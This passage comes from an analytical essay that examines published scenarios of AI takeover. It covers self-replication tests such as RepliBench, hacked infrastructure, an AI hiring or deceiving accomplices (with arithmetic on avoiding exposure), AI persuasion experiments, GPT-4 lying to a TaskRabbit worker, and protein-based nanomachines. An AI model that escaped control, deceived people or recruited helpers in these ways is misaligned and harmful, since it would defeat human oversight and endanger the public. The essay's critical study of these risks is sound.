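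So Alexander's idea is feasible but slow. In 2022, a research project called Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model on volunteers' graphics cards over the internet, at about one token per second. A hijacked network could also work on many problems at once, since each computer could handle another calculation while it waited. Two billion home computers could hold about four million copies of the trillion-parameter model, even with every piece stored four times. The copies could do a great deal of research if the work divided into separate tasks. They would be much worse at anything that required a quick response, such as repelling people trying to remove them.

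The AI could shrink itself instead. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 15 GB and fits on one good home computer, but it would be far less capable than the original. Alternatively, the AI could break into a data centre and use its AI chips. That would solve the speed problem, but the owners pay a lot for those chips and are likely to notice if they can't use them.

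Alexander wrote before large language models existed, and a future AI might need much less memory. In 2026, though, the AI systems best able to break into computers are poorly suited to running on the computers they would most easily find.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

An AI would have to copy itself before it could run on other computers. AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025, divides this into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that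 none of the models posed a credible threat of copying itself in the real world.

By December 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60 percent in AISI's self-copying tests, though the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures the related skill of breaking out of the closed environment in which an agent works.

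These tests examine the parts of the task separately, but an escaping AI would have to complete all of them in order without anybody stopping it. How hard the task looks also depends on what the testers provide. In a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, two open-weight models started separate copies of themselves, one in half of its trials and the other in nine tenths. The computer they were running on already held their files, so copying them was fairly ordinary system administration. A company's best model normally has no such access to its own files. It would have to break into the company's storage and then move about 1,000 GB out of the building.

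The models tested in RepliBench are now far behind the best models, and the break-ins of July 2026 suggest that current models would do better at the parts that involve hacking. The break-ins are weaker evidence about the other parts. In AISI's incident, no agent tried to leave its closed environment, and the institute's report does not describe any model trying to copy itself.

### Weapons, pumps and power stations

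Alexander's AI goes in one sentence from controlling every computer to controlling the ones that target nuclear weapons. In 2016, the year he published the FAQ, the US Government Accountability Office reported that a system for coordinating the country's nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. A virus could not have reached it over the internet. Launching American missiles also requires crews to act on an authenticated order, so an attacker who reached the targeting computers would still have to deceive people.

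Isolated systems have been breached before. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the virus inside. The same US office reported in 2018 that military testers had found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapons systems then under development. An AI might therefore reach some weapons with the help of an accomplice, which Alexander's virus does not have.

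Recent break-ins resemble these scenarios. Intruders reached a CIA system for analysing public information, an FBI database of warrants and computers at the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The CIA system held nothing classified. American officials suspect hackers with links to China, which has denied involvement.

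Civilian equipment is much easier to reach. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) notes that the energy sector has many old systems that weren't designed for the internet. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, named electricity switches, dams, factory lines and refrigeration among the physical processes at risk. Hackers have already attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. Boston 25 News reports that a failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025, which the UK and EU countries blame on Russia, could have left 500,000 people without electricity.

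AI has begun to contribute to such attacks. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* describes a campaign against industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and other machinery. One expert quoted in PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk it is an active threat* suspected that people affiliated with Iran were responsible. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75 percent had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

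All of these attacks stop or damage equipment. Using hacked equipment to build something is much harder, because a pump can only move fluid, and a factory still needs deliveries, repairs and staff who don't notice that it is making the wrong product. Robots and automated laboratories, the machines that Bostrom had in mind, are more flexible, but people load and maintain most of them. For now, hacking physical equipment would more often help an AI threaten people than replace their manual work.

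A threat might be enough for Alexander's purposes, and the AI could make a serious one without nuclear weapons by threatening to cut off electricity to several large cities. But the AI would run on computers that use the same electricity, and a nuclear war would destroy many of the machines that held its copies. People might reasonably doubt that it would carry out a threat that could destroy it, although the consequences could be terrible if they were wrong.

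### Disconnecting the machines

People could also respond by disconnecting their computers. Governments can do this on a large scale. In January 2011, Egypt cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days. Security agencies recommend disconnecting on a smaller scale as routine protection. Haigh advised organizations to take old systems offline if they could not monitor them properly, and to make sure they could isolate infected systems while keeping essential services running. In Combs (2026), *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond to cyber attacks*, an FBI official gives similar advice about devices that control critical infrastructure.

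Disconnecting everything would do far more damage. Hospitals, payments and food deliveries depend on networks, and so do the engineers who would have to coordinate the repair. An official who only suspected an AI takeover would hesitate to order a shutdown. Alexander's AI could also threaten to retaliate against any country that tried one.

The effect of a network shutdown would depend on where the AI kept its pieces. A copy spread over several countries would stop working as soon as one of them cut its connections, unless it had spares elsewhere. A copy whose 125 computers were all in one city could survive a national shutdown, but it would lose contact with other copies, and local providers could still cut it off. Even a successful shutdown would leave pieces of the AI on millions of computers, which people would have to clean or replace before reconnecting them.

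An AI that stayed hidden would face less of this danger, since nobody would have a reason to accept the disruption of a shutdown. Bostrom's AI therefore conceals its abilities until it no longer needs human infrastructure. Alexander's AI has to announce itself to bargain, while its opponents can still turn off the power.

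## Persuading and hiring people to act

An AI that pays or persuades people to work for it does not have to reveal itself or control any machinery. Alexander devoted his essay "No Physical Substrate, No Problem" to this idea in April 2015 and returned to it a year later in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. The FAQ describes a technological way for an AI to use human civilization, through a virus that infects every computer, and a social way, through manipulating people. The social way needs far less equipment, since a text channel may be enough.

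### The argument from rulers and founders

Like Bostrom, Alexander saw no reason to expect an AI to be clueless about people. He wrote that persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but one that a sufficiently intelligent mind could still learn. He mentioned "charming sociopaths", who win friends and followers without normal human emotions, which suggests that a persuader need not share the feelings it exploits. A superintelligence might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it dealt with.

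Alexander's historical example was Hitler, who used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander treated Hitler as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do, just as he treated Nakamoto as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer could do.

Rulers and founders of movements rely on other people for nearly all the physical work, and those people act because of something the leader said or wrote. A president who orders a bridge never touches the steel, and most generals never fire at the enemy. An AI can also speak and write, so it could in principle get the same work done.

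Rulers are weak evidence for Alexander's argument that an AI could gain power through words, because rulers mostly use words to direct power they already have. An official obeys a president's letter partly because the president can dismiss officials, and a soldier who ignores an order may go to prison. Nobody would act on the same letter from a stranger. An AI starting from nothing would have to use words to create power. Founders of movements are better evidence, because some of them did start with very little.

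Alexander also raised the stranger possibility that a superintelligence might find a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts listeners into an obedient trance. He admitted that this sounded silly to him, but thought nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. Nobody has found anything like it. Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but they don't make people obey. The rest of his argument does not depend on the trance.

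### Bodies, allies and years

Hitler joined a tiny party in 1919 and became chancellor in 1933. He tried to seize power by force in 1923 and went to prison. In the election of May 1928, after nearly nine years of speeches, his party won 2.6 percent of the vote. In July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work, it won 37 percent. His oratory had not improved enough to explain that increase. The party still did not have a majority, but conservative politicians who thought they could control Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him.

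Hitler's career shows what a gifted speaker could do in a country in crisis, with a party, a private army, powerful allies and more than thirteen years. Alexander attributed Hitler's rise to two skills. A superintelligence might be better at both and still lack favorable conditions, as Hitler did in 1928.

He had also chosen one success from many attempts, as he did with Nakamoto. Germany had plenty of nationalist agitators after the First World War, and hardly anyone remembers the others. An AI would have one advantage, because failure would harm it less. A failed revolutionary may be dead or in prison, while an AI could try again under another name, provided nobody had worked out who was behind the first attempt.

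Leaders can do without physical presence for a time. Ruhollah Khomeini spent more than fourteen years in exile before the Iranian revolution of 1979, and his supporters smuggled cassettes of his sermons into the country. This is about as close as a successful revolutionary has come to acting through words alone. But Khomeini was already a senior cleric when he left, with former students all over Iran and a network of mosques to copy and play the tapes, and he flew home to take power in person.

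A reader of Understanding AI doubted that software could build a movement from scratch, because movements depend on true believers who share a social life. But the reader thought QAnon, the American conspiracy theory, was an exception that could easily have started with a bot on a forum. QAnon began in October 2017 with anonymous posts signed "Q". Their author never appeared in public, but believers marched, harassed people and took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

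QAnon is good evidence that an author can move people to physical action through text alone, but it offers little evidence that the author can choose the action. Q's earliest posts predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on a particular morning. She was not, but the movement grew anyway because believers made up their own explanations and pursued their own quarrels. Such followers might be enough for an AI that wanted to cause disorder, but an AI that needed a particular machine delivered to a particular address would have more trouble.

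People have already campaigned to keep an AI model available, as far as anyone knows without its prompting. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company gave paying customers access to the old model again within days. Some users described the model as a friend, and affection for it led people to start petitions and cancel subscriptions. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

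The best reply to the historical objections is that an AI need not be a lone agitator. Cold Takes compared a large set of AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The essay argued that such a population should worry people even if none of its members is cleverer than a human. Many copies of one AI could work for each other, and they might not have the rivalries that break up human conspiracies. This answers the objection about allies fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the one about bodies, because someone on Earth would still have to do the physical work.

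### One accomplice or thousands

An AI may not need a movement if Bostrom was right that one accomplice, taking instructions from an ordinary screen, would probably be enough for the covert preparation phase. That depends on what the accomplice has to do. In Bostrom's main example, the person only receives and mixes some vials. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later version, in which a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". People with that access are far rarer than gullible people on the internet, and they are more likely to understand what they are making.

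The word "accomplice" covers several quite different relations between an AI and the people who help it.

| Helper | What the AI needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A paid worker who does not know the employer | Money, an account that can pay, and a task that looks ordinary | The worker does the job badly, asks what it is for, or loses interest when the pay stops |
| A deceived helper | A false story that stays consistent | The helper checks the story with somebody else |
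| A willing follower | A cause or a relationship that the person values | The follower has other aims, talks to friends, or changes sides |
| An institution that obeys | Legal authority, or an official who gives orders on its behalf | Auditors, courts, rivals or colleagues overrule the order |

Hiring is the easiest way for a bodiless AI to find people to act for it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argued that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough for this. A program can open an email account, make phone calls with a synthetic voice, rent computers, and hire freelancers or even permanent staff. It could use a website such as TaskRabbit for odd jobs.

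Cegłowski mocked the idea that an AI could persuade people to give it factories, DNA or internet access. His criticism is more convincing for large favours than for small ones, since few people would give a stranger a factory but many would deliver a parcel for a stranger.

An AI could split a large job into small ones so that no worker sees the purpose. One person might rent a storage unit, another receive equipment, and a third connect it. This suits tasks that divide neatly and need little judgement. But when something goes wrong, a worker who does not know the purpose cannot tell which details matter. Someone assembling laboratory equipment from written instructions may not notice a contaminated sample, and the AI would see only what the worker's camera showed.

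Deception can get people to do much worse things than they would knowingly do for money. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within hours. They said men they took for television producers had paid them to play pranks on strangers. The men had rehearsed harmless pranks with them first, so neither woman needed to be wicked or especially foolish to take part. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges. But the men met the women in person and supplied the poison, and an AI without a body would have to find someone to do both.

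Video calls have since made some of that personal contact easier to fake. In early 2024, human criminals tricked an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million after a video call with several apparent colleagues, all of them AI-generated imitations. The employee had suspected the email inviting him to the call, but seeing familiar faces reassured him, and the deception lasted until he checked with head office. The case also shows how an AI without legal authority might get an institution to obey it, by impersonating someone who has that authority.

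Getting an institution to knowingly obey an AI is harder. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. Rama remained responsible for the system and could take back any authority the title gave it. An AI seeking lasting control would need officials to keep obeying it even after the person who appointed it changed his mind.

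Some people will knowingly commit crimes for an employer they have never met. Russia's Wagner Group used the messaging app Telegram to recruit a young British man, Dylan Earl, who arranged for others to set fire to a London warehouse holding goods for Ukraine in March 2024. The attackers were careless, and police arrested Earl the following month. An AI could have sent the same messages, but it would probably have had the same difficulties.

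A simple calculation shows why an AI that wanted to stay hidden would prefer to offer people ordinary jobs rather than criminal ones. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each person agrees and does the work with probability *a*, makes a report that leads investigators to the AI with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores the message. The chance that the AI gets its helper before it is exposed is *a* / (*a* + *r*).

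If the AI openly asks for help with a crime, perhaps one person in a thousand agrees and one in a hundred makes a useful report. The AI then has only about a 9 percent chance (0.001 / 0.011) of finding a helper before someone makes a useful report. If it offers a normal job at good pay, perhaps half agree and one in a thousand makes a useful report, which raises the chance to about 99.8 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the real rate of useful reports could be tiny, because people report huge numbers of suspicious messages and investigators follow up very few.

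The same arithmetic applies to the disagreement between Bostrom and Lee. If an AI has a 99.8 percent chance of recruiting each helper without being exposed, it runs little risk when it needs only one. If it needs a thousand, its chance of avoiding exposure is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible for a plan that needs only one or two people for simple tasks, but it is little guide to a plan that needs a staffed factory.

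Before any of this, an AI might also have to persuade the people who run it to give it internet access or leave it switched on.

### Experiments on persuasion

In Alexander's account, a superintelligence persuades people by understanding each of them deeply. The largest experiments on AI persuasion so far suggest that current models instead persuade people by giving them a lot of information.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect was the difference between the two groups' average final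 ratings. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. These are large effects for nine minutes of text. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

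The researchers then measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Talking with GPT-4.5 instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
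| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to Alexander's picture. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to a person, and none added as much as one point. All three used the person's stated views, and two also used details such as age, gender and party. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's experiences, two techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

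Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims. When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and the study did not find that models needed to be truthful to persuade people.

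This makes the result less useful to an AI looking for an accomplice. An AI arguing about immigration or taxes can draw on hundreds of published facts, but very few facts explain why a stranger should collect a package and tell nobody. The AI could invent some, but the stranger might look one up.

One finding does favour the scenarios. Picking the best of several replies raised the persuasive effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. An AI that shrank itself to fit on one home computer might therefore keep much of its ability to persuade.

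Evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews the research, cites a 2024 study in which messages that AI had matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. It also notes that most persuasion research has used British and American participants and questions of public policy. None of these short experiments tested an AI with the knowledge a friend gains from talking to someone every day for a year, which goes far beyond their age and party.

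Models can also change firmly held beliefs, which is harder than shifting a rating on tax policy. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 American believers in various conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The model was arguing for something true, which a deceptive AI would not be doing, but later research found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

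Models also compare well with human persuaders. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer their answers, sometimes towards wrong ones. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with the model about 68 percent of the time and with the humans about 60 percent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that models have also outperformed political consultants, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the finding to experts more generally. So the claim that machines lack social skill, which Alexander and Bostrom both had to argue against, no longer accurately describes how they perform in written conversation.

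The scenarios depend on accomplices who act, and a person can change their mind without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour in large experiments. Conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour too. This evidence is closer to the scenarios than evidence about attitudes alone, but a political act that the person regards as legitimate is much easier to ask for than secret help for an unknown employer.

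Averages are also the wrong measure for part of the problem. Unlike a politician, who needs to influence millions of people slightly, Bostrom's AI needs to influence one person strongly, and it can choose whom. If a message fails with 99,999 people out of 100,000, an experiment with a few thousand participants will probably record no effect, yet an AI that could reach ten million people would find about a hundred helpers. At nine minutes per conversation, one copy of a model could talk to 160 people a day, and in less than a year a thousand copies could talk to as many people as there are adults in Britain. But those people would have to be willing to talk, and some would report the AI long before it had contacted them all.

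### AI systems that have engaged people

The first well-known case is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

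The researchers set the goal, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse. Many people nevertheless retold the exercise as the story of an AI that hired a human on its own. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could not survive and spread by itself. The model did come up with the lie, and it worked. The exercise is decent evidence that the model could deceive a worker over a trivial task, but almost no evidence on whether it could find, pay and supervise one.

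By 2025, agents could do more of the work. In the AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, several models each have a computer and share a group chat. Sage gave them the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. The agents wrote the story, announced the event and recruited a volunteer to host it, and in June 2025 about two dozen people came to a San Francisco park to hear it. The agents also wasted days on details they had made up, including a mailing list. People came for fun, and the main attraction was that AI had organized the event, which an AI that had to hide its identity could not have offered.

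The AI agents that ran shops for Anthropic and Andon Labs relied on paid workers, while the companies supplied the money and set the goal of making a profit. The shops are the clearest cases of people doing regular physical work at an AI's direction, and they suggest that workers do not much mind who gives the instructions as long as somebody reliable pays. The trouble over time off at the San Francisco shop suggests that managing people may be harder for an AI than hiring them.

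A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to make such arrangements routine. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents can search the listings and book people directly through software. Its founder, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo, advertised it as a way for AI to get things done in the physical world. The site is a commercial version of the third of Bostrom's exits. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days.

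There were far more workers than jobs. A reporter for *Wired* who offered his services soon after the launch earned nothing. One task, delivering flowers to Anthropic's office supposedly in gratitude for its AI, turned out to be publicity for a start-up. In jobs like this, the agent was a go-between for a person who had set the goal and put up the money, not yet an AI hiring people for its own purposes. But a worker booked by an agent can't easily tell whether a person set the goal, and few would try to find out for a job as small as delivering flowers.

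## Making machines from mail-order DNA

In the best-known early scenario, the hired person only has to mix the contents of some vials. The vials contain proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which then builds better machines. If the plan worked, the AI would soon need no more hired people. Yudkowsky described the plan in his chapter for the 2008 collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, and Bostrom reprinted it in a box in *Superintelligence*.

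### Five steps in a week

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. DNA specifies their order, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Companies have sold custom DNA by mail for decades. The table shows Yudkowsky's five steps, the level of ability Bostrom thought each required, and how the prospects for each have changed.

| Step | Ability needed, according to Bostrom | Change since 2008 |
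|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve the protein folding problem well enough to design proteins for chosen roles | Superhuman | Much easier, but unfinished |
| 2. Email the sequences to companies that make DNA and deliver it by courier | Human | Cheaper, with more checks |
| 3. Pay, blackmail or fool somebody into receiving the vials and mixing them | Human | Easier to arrange, still hard to do well |
| 4. Obtain a primitive machine in liquid that accepts outside instructions | None beyond the design work in step 1 | Nobody has shown that it is possible |
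| 5. Use it to build better machines, and those to build better ones still, up to molecular nanotechnology | Superhuman | Nobody has shown that it is possible |

Yudkowsky compared the machine in step 4 to a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by reading instructions copied from DNA. He suggested that the AI might send the machine instructions as patterns of sound, through a speaker attached to the beaker.

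Bostrom's AI uses its technology research superpower twice, first to design self-assembling proteins and later to develop advanced machines from the primitive one. He thought human intelligence was enough for the rest, including the planning, since a human had thought of the whole scheme. He also assumed the AI already had internet access.

He was right that ordering DNA doesn't take genius. But in his account, step 4 requires no work of its own, because the machine forms as soon as the helper mixes the vials. This assumes that a good enough designer can get a complicated machine right without testing the parts first.

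Yudkowsky's timetable rests on the same assumption. He estimated that the plan might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding, and noted that some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround. That leaves four days for the courier, the mixing and the building, and no time for a second order if the first one fails. At a millionfold speed-up, an AI would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week. Yudkowsky thought it might find a better way, perhaps using a faster courier or electric fields that alter the chemistry of living things.

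### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

The American engineer Eric Drexler had proposed the main idea in a 1981 paper. He argued that engineers could design proteins as parts for simple molecular machines, which could then build stronger machines from other materials. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide audience. It centered on the assembler, a machine that would hold reactive molecules and press them together in chosen places, much as a factory robot fits parts. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything that is chemically stable, including more assemblers.

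Such machines would be almost useless unless they could copy themselves, as the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley explained in *Scientific American* in 2001. A machine that placed a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. But if the machine consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself every second, one minute of doubling would produce 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, machines. Together they could make the 30 grams in under a thousandth of a second.

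Smalley did not believe that anybody could build such a machine. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he argued that the machine would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them and could not be released.

Drexler replied in open letters, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two men. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. He took ribosomes, which build proteins from instructions without them, as proof that molecular machines can do programmed assembly. His proposed machines would bring larger reactive molecules together mechanically, without controlling each atom separately.

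Smalley accepted Drexler's example of the ribosome but used it to argue against him. The blog post *grey goo is unlikely* quotes his claim that to make atoms react in just the desired way, "You need something very much like an enzyme". Smalley argued that enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things, so an assembler that relied on them could never make steel or a computer chip. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and Smalley replied that Drexler was then no longer describing real chemistry.

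Neither persuaded the other, and Smalley died in 2005. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing systems might eventually reach, and it recommended experiments.

Yudkowsky's plan depends on both kinds of chemistry. The machine in step 4 is made of proteins in liquid, the kind of molecular machinery Smalley agreed exists in nature. In step 5, its descendants work with much stronger materials, and Smalley thought this step was impossible. If he was right, a superintelligence that completed the first four steps would have something like an unusual microbe. It could still be very useful or very dangerous, but it could not replace power stations and chip factories.

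### Predicting a protein and designing one

People often say that AI has already solved step 1, because of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median score was about 92 out of 100, roughly the accuracy of a laboratory measurement. In 2022 Yudkowsky said that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without enormous computers, but that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2.

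He had a fair point, because AlphaFold 2 can run on one good graphics card. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years, so it did not solve the problem by pure thought. This also supports Kelly's view that thinking has to wait for experiments, most of which had already been done in this case.

Predicting protein shapes is also only part of step 1. As Yudkowsky worded it, the AI has to generate DNA for proteins that fill specific roles in a complex chemical process. This is protein design, which starts with a wanted function and works back to a sequence. A chain of 100 amino acids, each one of the 20 common types, has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. A tool that predicts shapes helps a designer check a candidate sequence, but the designer still has to find candidates worth checking.

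Drexler argued in 1981 that designing proteins might in one respect be easier than predicting how natural ones fold, because an engineer can choose proteins that fold predictably, while a biologist has to explain whatever nature provides. He has proved partly right. In November 2003, days before his exchange with Smalley appeared, a team led by the biochemist David Baker published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature. AlphaFold 2 succeeded at prediction 17 years later.

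Top7 did nothing except hold its shape, but designed proteins have since done useful work. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on self-assembling protein particles that Baker's institute had designed, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch with the help of AI. His group has also made protein axles that sit inside protein rings and look like the parts of a tiny motor, but nothing drives the rings, so they only move at random.

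### Why designs still need a laboratory

The best recent evidence on step 1 is OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), which describes general-purpose models that design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five proteins involved in cancer, immune disease and other conditions, and had to design small proteins that would attach to them. It wrote programs to generate the shapes. A specialized model then proposed sequences for those shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which designs to make.

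The laboratory company Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, about 11 percent, attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. OpenAI also ran easier tests, in which the model started with more of the answer.

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
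|---|---|---|
| New proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for three entirely new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New sequences for known binding proteins | 189 | 109 (58%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |

The model succeeded most often when it modified something that already worked and least often when the shape was new. An AI building Yudkowsky's machine would face one of the harder tasks, because no existing protein machine does what the AI needs.

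An 11 percent success rate is good for this kind of work. OpenAI acknowledged that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had reported higher rates, though the two studies filtered their designs and defined success differently. Some scientists suspect that the language models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI responded that for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. That makes simple copying less likely in that case. Predicting a protein's full structure remained a weakness.

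Nobody knew in advance which 35 designs would work. The specialized models had already picked the most promising candidates, and about nine in ten still failed. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post about a model for cell research, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (2025), that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

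Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working. If the AI orders one design for each part, the chance that all ten work is 0.11¹⁰, or about one in four billion. If it orders 46 designs for each part and has all 460 tested, the chance of finding at least one good design for every part is about 95 percent. Testing makes the project feasible, but it takes time and somebody has to do it.

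A superintelligence would presumably design better proteins than GPT-6.2, but to succeed without tests it would need to be extremely reliable. A bacterial ribosome, for example, contains more than 50 proteins. If a machine had 50 parts and each had a 99 percent chance of working, all of them would work on the first attempt only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Even this is generous, because attaching to a target is much simpler than being part of a machine. The parts would have to find each other in the liquid, fit together in the right order and keep moving without sticking to anything else. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to reproduce on its own in the laboratory. They had removed every gene they could, but they did not know what 149 of the remaining ones did. The bacterium shows that self-copying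 machines made of protein and DNA are possible, but engineers have no comparable machine designed from scratch.

### Laboratories that take orders from software

If testing is unavoidable, the AI needs regular access to a laboratory, not just one gullible person with a beaker. Yudkowsky originally wrote of laboratories that offer "peptide sequencing", which means reading a short protein rather than making one. His later versions describe firms that receive a DNA sequence by email and send back proteins. Laboratory access has become much easier to get, and some companies now test proteins as well as make them. Adaptyv Bio, in Switzerland, accepts protein designs through a website, makes the proteins and returns measurements of how well they bind, so the customer never needs to handle a vial.

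AI models have also begun to direct automated laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of making a standard fluorescent protein using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, it had cut the cost by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result.

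A laboratory like that could test the 460 designs from the example above in one round. The hardest part for the AI would be having to run the rounds in sequence, since each depends on the results of the one before. If a round takes three weeks and the machine needs ten of them, the project takes seven months, about thirty times as long as Yudkowsky's estimate. An AI could shorten this by learning more from each round or by running several projects at once, but proteins would still take time to make.

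At Ginkgo, people still prepared the chemicals, loaded them into the machines and removed the used plates. The goal was to improve a number in a well-understood process. Building a new kind of machine would involve more varied work, and somebody would have to find out why an experiment had gone wrong. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) gave the example of a colleague who accidentally contaminates the samples, which a distant AI might never discover.

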